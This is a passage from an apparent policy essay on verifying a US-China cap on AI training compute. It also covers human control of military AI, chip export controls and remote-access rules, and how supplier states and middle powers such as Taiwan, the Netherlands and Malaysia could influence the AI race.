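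The first list of each country's chips would be the hardest to trust, because the United States and China already own very large numbers of them. China would also have to declare chips smuggled in despite American export controls, which would show the United States how many had got through and might help it find the smugglers. The United States would probably have to promise not to use the declarations for enforcement, because otherwise China would have a reason to cheat from the start.

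To learn what a data centre is doing, inspectors would need access to the machines or to a record of their work. A rival could use a full list of sites to choose targets. Hendrycks and his co-authors would welcome that, since they want every project to remain vulnerable to attack, but a government that expected war might refuse to hand over the list because of that risk.

Limits on how models are used are the most intrusive. A developer can copy a finished model onto another machine in minutes. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it would fit on a single drive. Inspectors could never be sure that a state had deleted every copy of a model, as they can be when they watch it cut up a missile. An agreement therefore has to stop developers before they finish training a forbidden model.

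### A cap on large training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train one model. Biden's 2023 executive order used this figure as the level above which companies had to report their training runs. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. One chip then does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so reaching the cap takes about 2.9 million chip-days. The time a secret run needs is

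days = 2.9 million ÷ number of hidden chips

For a state that owns a million such chips, the results are:

| Hidden chips | Share of the state's chips | Days to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 580 |
| 16,000 | 1.6% | 181 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 58 |

Inspectors could check the cap in the following steps:

1. Each state declares its data centres, the serial numbers of its chips, and every training run above a tenth of the cap.
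2. Inspectors compare the lists with chipmakers' sales records and count the chips at a random selection of sites.
3. During a declared run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model. It keeps the copies but gives inspectors a fingerprint of each one, a short number that would change if anyone altered the copy.
4. Inspectors later choose a few stretches of the run at random. The developer produces the saved copies, which must match their fingerprints, and repeats those stretches of training on a machine that both sides trust. Each result must be almost identical to the next saved copy.
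5. Inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with the time for which the chips were running. If the developer cannot account for some of that time, they ask for an explanation and a visit.
6. If the explanation fails, they report a suspected breach, and the other state decides how to respond.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed the saved copies and repeated stretches in 2023. No two rival states have tried the method.

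Inside declared data centres, inspectors would need to check only a small number of chips to have a good chance of detecting a violation. Suppose a state secretly uses 16,000 of its million declared chips for forbidden work, and inspectors can recognise that work on any chip they examine. If they examine n chips at random while the work is under way, the chance of finding at least one involved in it is 1 − 0.984ⁿ, which is 80 per cent for 100 chips and 99 per cent for 300.

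Random checks of declared chips can't find undeclared ones. For those, inspectors would have to rely on gaps in sales records, intelligence and informants. With cooling and other equipment, 16,000 chips might draw about 22 megawatts, which is hard to hide on one site. If the state split them among 40 sites, each would draw about half a megawatt, roughly as much as a few hundred homes. Training across so many sites is slower and harder, but a patient government might accept that.

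The inspectors must also work quickly. If they need a month to notice a discrepancy, a month to get access and a month to agree on what they found, they could still catch a run on 16,000 chips halfway through. A run on 50,000 chips would have passed the cap a month before they reported it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and tries to detect a loss of that size in time. The equivalent threshold for the cap is 16,000 chips for six months. Chips are easier to track in one respect, because anyone with a list can count them exactly. With a measurement error of 1 per cent, a reprocessing plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year could lose 80 kilograms without anyone noticing.

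The American negotiator Paul Nitze considered verification effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to respond. A training run slightly over the cap would give a state little more advantage than one just under it. A run ten times the cap might give it a large advantage, but would need 160,000 chips for six months and about 220 megawatts of power. A violation of that size would be difficult to hide. This is the best argument that inspectors could enforce a cap set near the frontier.

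The argument is much weaker for a low cap. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a level that 160 chips, housed in twenty ordinary servers, could reach in six months. The treaty would therefore also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This approach gives more protection against a dangerous model, but inspectors would have to look for small server rooms as well as data centres the size of a power station.

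A fixed cap on training computation limits AI abilities less as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then two years from now a training run of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. A violator would then need to hide about 1,800 chips instead of 16,000. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and the state that expected to gain from the old limit could refuse each time.

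Developers have also made training harder to recognise. Older methods required thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors could have looked for heavy traffic between them. Developers now train reasoning models largely by having them generate answers and scoring the results, which looks more like serving customers. A cap on training also would not prevent a company from getting better results from a permitted model by letting it work longer on each problem.

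### The secrets that inspectors would see

Inspectors who check a training run might learn how the leading developer builds its models, knowledge that Washington accuses China of trying to steal. Fingerprints reduce this risk because they reveal nothing about the model. Repeating stretches of the training run is harder to do without exposing secrets, since a machine has to process the actual copies of the model and the training data.

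One way to check limits without exposing secrets is to use a sealed machine that reports only whether the result matches what was declared. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts developed a device on this principle to measure plutonium in containers from weapons programmes. It showed inspectors a red or green light and kept the measurements hidden, because these could reveal a weapon's design. The experts built prototypes, but the two governments never put the system into use.

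Each side must also be sure that the other has not tampered with the monitoring machine. An inspected state would worry that the machine secretly sent out data, and inspectors would worry that it always reported compliance. Similar suspicions already affect ordinary chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, as American politicians were calling for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept monitoring software that only an American company could examine.

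The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets in another way. When one party demands an inspection at short notice, the inspected state may cover equipment, log off its computers, and limit sample tests to whether a listed chemical is present. Inspectors can then look for nerve gas without learning a company's other secrets. In an AI data centre the evidence is on the computers, so inspectors could not do their work if the host logged off the machines. Even with these protections, no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

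Military data centres are the biggest problem. Both governments would want to exempt them, but even a small unchecked exemption would make the cap useless. If it covered 5 per cent of a state's million chips, those 50,000 chips could reach the cap in 58 days. Inspectors might accept a sealed military site if they could confirm how many chips were inside and limit how fast data moved between them, without seeing the data.

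### Checking for a human

A cap on training is easier to check than a promise to keep humans in military decisions. Violating the cap requires running thousands of machines for weeks or months, whereas a government can break the promise by changing one software setting, and the only trace may be in its own records.

Even with every record, inspectors might not be able to tell whether a human had controlled an attack, because an officer can approve one without really deciding anything. An officer who approves 120 targets an hour spends an average of 30 seconds on each. The records would show a human decision every time, and the state could truthfully say it had kept its promise. To judge whether the officer had exercised any control, inspectors would have to know what he saw, how often he refused, and what happened to officers who refused too often. No armed force would show a rival this in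 wartime, and inspections in peacetime might not reveal how it behaves in war.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. His warning applies even to governments that intend to keep humans in charge of those decisions. A commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't, so each side will be tempted to loosen its rules if it suspects that the other already has.

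The 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is just as hard to verify but probably easier to keep. A human decision to launch takes minutes at most, so most leaders would gain little by leaving it to a machine. The main exception is a leader who fears that a surprise attack would kill everyone with the authority to retaliate, as Soviet leaders did when they built the "dead hand" system. Governments could reduce that fear by protecting their leaders and communications, which requires no inspections. The temptation to hand decisions to machines is greater with drones, because a drone that chooses its own target acts faster and still works when the enemy has jammed its radio link.

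## How third parties could change the outcome

Third parties are states or bodies, other than the leading rivals, whose choices affect the race. They have influence because the United States and China need foreign machines, memory and data centres to race at full speed, and would need foreign chipmakers' sales records to check an agreement on AI. Many third parties are middle powers, which have no leading AI programme but do have wealth, technology or diplomatic weight that matters to the leaders. They can withhold supplies, host data centres, build competing models or form coalitions. Suppliers currently have the most influence over the race, but most of them rely on the United States for their defence, and they have mostly used their influence to help it.

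### The route of a leading chip

Chipmakers need machines from ASML, a Dutch company, to make leading AI chips. They print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a very short wavelength. Only ASML makes EUV machines. It depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and on a light source that its subsidiary builds in California.

In Taiwan, TSMC uses these machines to make processors for Nvidia and most of its competitors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package, and other companies build the packages into servers.

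One government's refusal to sell matters most where customers cannot soon buy elsewhere:

| Step | Country | Alternatives | When a refusal would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | None | After a year or more, or sooner if ASML also stopped servicing machines |
| Processors and packaging | Taiwan | Samsung, Intel, TSMC's plant in Arizona, all with limited capacity | Within months |
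| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Micron in the United States, with a smaller output | Within months |

Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China, and in September 2023 it began requiring export licences for the company's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines while they could, and China's share of ASML's machine sales roughly doubled that year, to 29 per cent.

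The same month, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. American controls were meant to stop China at 14 to 16 nanometres (a smaller number means a more advanced process). *Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the phone the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits. SMIC could make such chips on older machines by exposing each layer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. The Dutch refusal therefore made advanced chips expensive and scarce in China but did not keep them out.

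Dutch policy was also never fully independent of the United States. In December 2024, the United States claimed authority over more foreign-made chipmaking equipment and put new controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions because their own controls matched American aims, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains. A supplier country can therefore run its own licensing system if it agrees with Washington, but American law may apply to its factories if it doesn't.

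When the United States tightened its controls in October 2023, Rhodium Group's *All In* described the policy as a bet that partners would eventually go along with it and that American innovation would outpace Chinese substitutes. Partners have largely gone along, but it is still unclear whether American innovation will outpace the substitutes.

### Chips that nobody is delivering

Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's older H200 chips if the US Commerce Department approves the sale, but they may not buy its Blackwell chips or the newer Rubin generation. Until January 2026 the department refused H200 applications by default, and it now considers each one separately. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits a company's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the number it ships to US customers. The buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. An independent laboratory must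 test the chips in the United States, where they also incur a 25 per cent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters report in Republic World, says that Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them could in principle reach the training cap of 10²⁶ operations in about five days. Beijing is giving up this computing power to protect its own chipmakers.

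On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter, and Kress gave no reason for stopping, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Six days later Trump helped Jensen Huang, who had long campaigned for such sales, return as chief executive. Sales may therefore resume, but in late November Beijing and Nvidia were restricting the H200 trade more than Washington was.

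### Whether export controls have slowed China

Many of the figures cited by both sides in this dispute come from people with an interest in the answer. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huang, who wants to sell chips to China, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much of China's computing power comes from chips in other countries.

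| Measure | Figure | Source | Suggests that controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of world AI compute | About 10%, against 70% for the United States | Kahl | Slowed China |
| Huawei's AI chips in 2025 | At most 200,000 | Kessler | Slowed China |
| Chinese AI compute rented abroad | A quarter by the end of 2026, a third a year later | Singh | Slowed China |
| Chinese suppliers' share of their home market | 41% in 2025, at most 10% before 2023 | Chan | Hastened its chip industry |
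| H200s that Beijing has kept out | About 600,000 | Republic World | Hastened its chip industry |

The two sets of figures are compatible. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would buy 100 units of computing power a year, ten of them from Chinese suppliers. With controls they can get only 60 units, but Chinese suppliers provide 41 per cent of those, or about 25. Chinese chipmakers would then sell more than twice as much, even though the country as a whole would have much less computing power. Market share, which Nvidia often cites, therefore cannot show whether the controls have slowed China.

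The quality of Chinese models is also hard to interpret. They trail American models by only about seven months, which could mean that the controls have failed. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they cannot legally buy. His claim needs confirmation. If it is true, the quality of these models is evidence that chips are getting past the controls, but it is little evidence of how good Chinese chips are. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

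The controls may also help the United States for a few years and harm it later. Suppose they halve China's computing power at the start, and that it would have doubled every year without them. If the protected Chinese industry then raises growth to 2.5 times a year, China makes up the loss in about three years. If growth rises only to 2.2 times a year, it takes about seven, and nobody knows the true rates. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 can therefore favour controls that someone who expects it in 2045 would oppose, even if they agree on every figure in the table.

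### Renting what one cannot buy

Chinese companies that cannot buy Blackwell chips have been able to rent them abroad, without the chips entering China. For example, a data centre operator in Malaysia buys the chips, and a Chinese company sends its code and data there over the internet, trains its model, and copies the trained model back to China. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each to train a model on rented servers.

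This trade helped make Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed of helping to divert some of them to China, which the company denies. Customs officers might find a smuggled chip, but they have no way to see who is using a rented server in Johor.

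In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether this covered rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that, under BIS's older advice, a company selling computing power ships nothing to the user and so needs no licence.

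On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) calls the chips "super intelligence" technology, again meaning AI in general. The rule has two main parts for host countries:

1. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power.
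2. Anyone who sends such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil needs a licence, whoever the final customer is, unless that customer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States.

The limit in the first part is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as about 15,800 units. The limit equals about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips to run a modest service or train a small model, but not enough to compete at the frontier.

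A company might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of twenty operators. The rule addresses this by adding together "linked" data centres that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the operators might not know that they have the same customer. The rule also covers chips already in place. An operator that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit must get authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and one that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

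Courts may have to decide whether BIS can do this. BIS now argues that renting of this kind has been illegal since 2023, but it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. A defendant could cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that it didn't already have that power.

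### What hosts can ask for

Under the rule, an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence if its supplier reports the shipment, but a Malaysian company needs Washington's approval for each one. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that officials will also consider how well the host country enforces its own export controls and how far it cooperates with them. Officials can add countries to the current list of five. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that if a government tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict its exports or tighten its access to American technology.

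Countries that host data centres still have leverage. American officials cannot enter a data centre in Johor without Malaysian permission, so the US rule on remote access to AI chips works much better if Malaysia helps. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) says Malaysia's trade minister announced shortly before the rule that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Inspectors would need records like these under an agreement on training runs. Malaysia could offer them to Washington in return for quicker licences, or to both rivals as a neutral host.

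Defying the rule would be harder for hosts. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the restrictions could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Kress said other buyers would buy the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, a host that refused the American conditions would lose its chips to a customer elsewhere, at no loss to Nvidia. Hosts have the most leverage when chips are plentiful and sites with electricity are scarce.

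The Gulf states have bargained from a stronger position because they have cheap energy and abundant capital. In 2024 G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, removed Huawei equipment from its systems and received $1.5 billion from Microsoft. In May 2025 Trump announced a huge American-Emirati data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and the rest would go to American companies building there. In return, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres.

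The deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 top-end chips for G42, about a third of the yearly figure reported in the press, and the same number for Humain, a Saudi company. Releasing chips in instalments lets Washington keep its influence after the host country has spent its money. The Gulf states can threaten to turn to Huawei, but the threat is weak while Huawei cannot meet demand in China. Their deal with Washington has moved some American computing power abroad without giving China much, so its main effect on the race has been to help the United States build faster.

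### A third laboratory

A country that built its own frontier model would reduce the chance that either rival could dominate everyone else. Among the middle powers, France has come closest with Mistral, a Paris company that is Europe's best-known AI laboratory and publishes many of its models. In September 2025 ASML, Europe's main supplier to the chip industry, bought a stake in Mistral for €1.3 billion. The investment was large for a European start-up but less than 1 per cent of what Amazon plans to spend this year. Mistral also trains its models on Nvidia chips, which the American government could withhold.

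Open-weight models from other countries could narrow the American lead over China more cheaply, but only if they are better than China's own. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead. If a French laboratory published a model four months behind the American frontier, Chinese companies could download it and the lead would fall to four months. A French model nine months behind would not change the lead, because China would already have a better one. Middle powers are now in the second situation, since the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

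For middle powers, open models are mainly a protection against losing access to AI. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep using it if the United States or China cuts off access to newer ones. The 18 days of American export controls on two Anthropic models in June gave foreign customers a reason to want that protection. But it does not restrain either rival. A third programme strong enough to do so would also join the race, and in most versions of the formal model, extra teams made a disaster more likely. A middle power deciding whether to build one would have to weigh its fear of domination against its fear of an accident.

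### Pooling compute, setting conditions and mediating

The European Union plans to spend €20 billion on up to five large AI data centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The whole programme, spread over several years, would cost about 3 per cent of what the four biggest American spenders planned for 2026 alone. It could support good public research and some European models. To produce a rival to the American leaders, member states would have to put all the chips in one place, but each government wants its own site.

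Europe's market gives it more influence. Under the EU's AI Act, developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train must normally assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. A company that has run the tests for Europe may as well use the results everywhere. But it can also withhold its models from the EU, as Meta did with some Llama models in 2024 because of EU regulations. A company on the verge of an intelligence explosion might use its best system only for its own research, and market rules would then not cover that system at the most dangerous moment.

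A third party can mediate without much power of its own. In April 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research. The list did not bind any government, but a neutral host can keep specialists in contact while their governments are quarrelling, and can draft texts that neither rival could accept if the other had written them.

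Ireland's campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons is an encouraging precedent. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and belonged to no military alliance, proposed at the United Nations that states stop the spread of the bomb. The General Assembly backed the idea unanimously in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Ireland succeeded because both superpowers came to want to keep the bomb from everyone else. A proposal that the superpowers restrain themselves would be harder to pass.

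### Amadori's coalition

Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens made such a proposal in 2025. They were not neutral analysts, since Miotti founded ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, their paper, assumes rapid progress and no international agreement. It concludes that the superpowers would race until one dominates the world, a losing state starts a major war, or humans lose control of AI. A middle power could neither compete nor stop the race alone. It would survive as an independent country only if a superpower won without a war, kept control of its AI, and then respected weaker countries that it could easily overrule.

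*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement that middle powers could begin without the superpowers. Members would forbid dangerous AI research at home and submit to checks. They would restrict trade with countries that stayed outside, beginning with the supplies that AI research needs. As more countries joined, staying out would become a greater disadvantage, until even the superpowers preferred to join.

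The proposal builds on existing leverage, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany together control several steps in the chip supply chain that neither rival can replace quickly. It could also start before Washington and Beijing agree, which answers a complaint about most treaties. A government that doubts superintelligence is near would still have a reason to join if it dislikes being at another country's mercy.

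Starting the coalition is the hardest part, because early members bear the full harm of any retaliation while every country benefits if the race stops, so each would prefer to join late. Adding members would not dilute the retaliation, since a US president can impose tariffs on thirty countries as easily as on one. The coalition therefore needs several major suppliers to act on the same day, but governments that share intelligence with the United States would struggle to keep such a plan secret.

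Trade restrictions would also affect the rivals unequally. American companies depend much more on new Taiwanese processors than Chinese companies do, partly because of American export controls. Washington would think the coalition was helping China catch up, whatever its members intended. The members could try to offset this by tightening the limits on China's access to chipmaking machines, but Beijing would then accuse them of acting for the United States.

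The United Nations could give such a coalition legitimacy but little force. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to approve the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel may help governments that cannot afford their own experts to judge AI companies' claims, but it cannot inspect laboratories. Both rivals can also veto any binding measure in the Security Council.

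A large majority of countries cannot constrain the most powerful ones without leverage over them. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it. Those states had nothing that the nuclear powers needed for their arsenals. A coalition on AI could include the countries that make the chips, so Amadori's proposal deserves more attention than the nuclear precedent suggests.

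### If Taiwan stopped selling to both sides

If Taiwan stopped all sales of AI chips to American and Chinese companies, including those that rent them abroad, existing data centres would keep running. Today's models would therefore still work, but nobody could expand as planned.

Take Kahl's shares of world compute, 70 for the United States and 10 for China, and suppose that both countries would otherwise double their total every year. Suppose also that American companies could get a tenth of their planned new chips elsewhere, from Intel, Samsung and TSMC's Arizona plant, while Chinese companies could get 40 per cent from Chinese suppliers, about the share these had in 2025. After two years the totals would be:

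| | Today | Normal trade | Taiwanese refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 280 | 91 |
| China | 10 | 40 | 22 |
| American advantage | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |

Both countries would have far less computing power than they had planned, but the United States would lose more. The assumption about China may overstate what Chinese suppliers can provide, because Huawei has used foreign memory and processors that TSMC made for an intermediary. If Chinese suppliers could provide only a tenth of the computing power China had planned, the American advantage would stay at seven to one.

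The delay might last about as long as it takes to build a factory. TSMC started work in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. With enough money and urgency, the United States might recover in three or four years if Taiwanese engineers were still willing to help. China would need longer to match today's best chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, but that it had not yet produced working chips. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was a realistic date for that.

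If the Netherlands blocked ASML's sales only to factories in the two rival countries, Nvidia would be little affected, because its chips are made in Taiwan. To have a larger effect, the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC and Samsung too, which would also hurt everyone who buys a phone or a car.

The United States could retaliate against Taiwan within days. TSMC needs American design software and American machines for etching and inspecting silicon. Washington could withhold them, take over the Arizona plant, impose tariffs or delay deliveries of weapons. Any one of these might end the refusal. But they would also reduce the supply of chips further, so a president would probably try threats first.

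China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, could do more harm with a blockade, which could stop the fuel ships that the island's power stations depend on. Many Taiwanese have hoped that the world's need for their chips would deter an attack, an idea they call the silicon shield. A refusal to sell chips would weaken that deterrent by giving the United States less reason to defend the island, and it might also give China less reason to hold back.

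Beijing also controls raw materials. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing banned exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for chip controls, and suspended the ban a year later. On 24 November 2026, days after the new American rule, it extended the suspension to 27 January. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that a ban on sales to the American military remains in force. According to The Straits Times and Voice of America, Beijing has not yet taken the countermeasures its Commerce Ministry threatened on 17 November. The short extension lets it threaten again in January.

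The Netherlands has already experienced this kind of retaliation. In the autumn of 2025, its government issued an order taking control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers on three continents began to run short of parts worth a few cents each. The Dutch government suspended the order within two months. Since China retaliated this way over simple chips, a country that withheld advanced ones should expect at least as strong a response.

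### Protection and leverage

The supplier whose leverage would work fastest would also risk the most by using it. Taiwan relies on American weapons and the hope of American help. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops to deter the North, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. None of them could replace this protection in the time an embargo would take to work.

The United States also depends on its allies. In September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American factories should make half of the chips America uses, with Taiwan making the other half. Taiwan's chief negotiator publicly refused. In May 2025, the Commerce Department dropped Biden's plan to sort countries into tiers for access to AI chips, partly because it would have harmed relations with dozens of them. An ally can sometimes refuse an American demand, especially when others object too. No ally has come close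 to the much larger step of refusing to supply the United States at all.

Taiwan's leverage is also shrinking. Under a trade agreement announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies will invest $250 billion in the United States, much of it in chipmaking. Each new American factory makes the United States less vulnerable if Taiwan later refuses to supply chips. China's effort to build its own chipmaking machines weakens Dutch leverage in the same way. A supplier that plans to make demands should therefore make them before its customers have alternatives, even though superintelligence may still seem remote to its voters.

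Supplier governments' best requests are probably ones that Washington could grant without falling behind. They could require a permanent serial number on every AI chip, keep the sales records in a form that both rivals would trust, and make new sales conditional on reporting serious accidents. These measures would annoy the companies, but they would not give China an advantage or tempt an American president to withdraw troops. If Washington and Beijing later wanted to limit training runs, they would already have much of the chip register that inspectors need.
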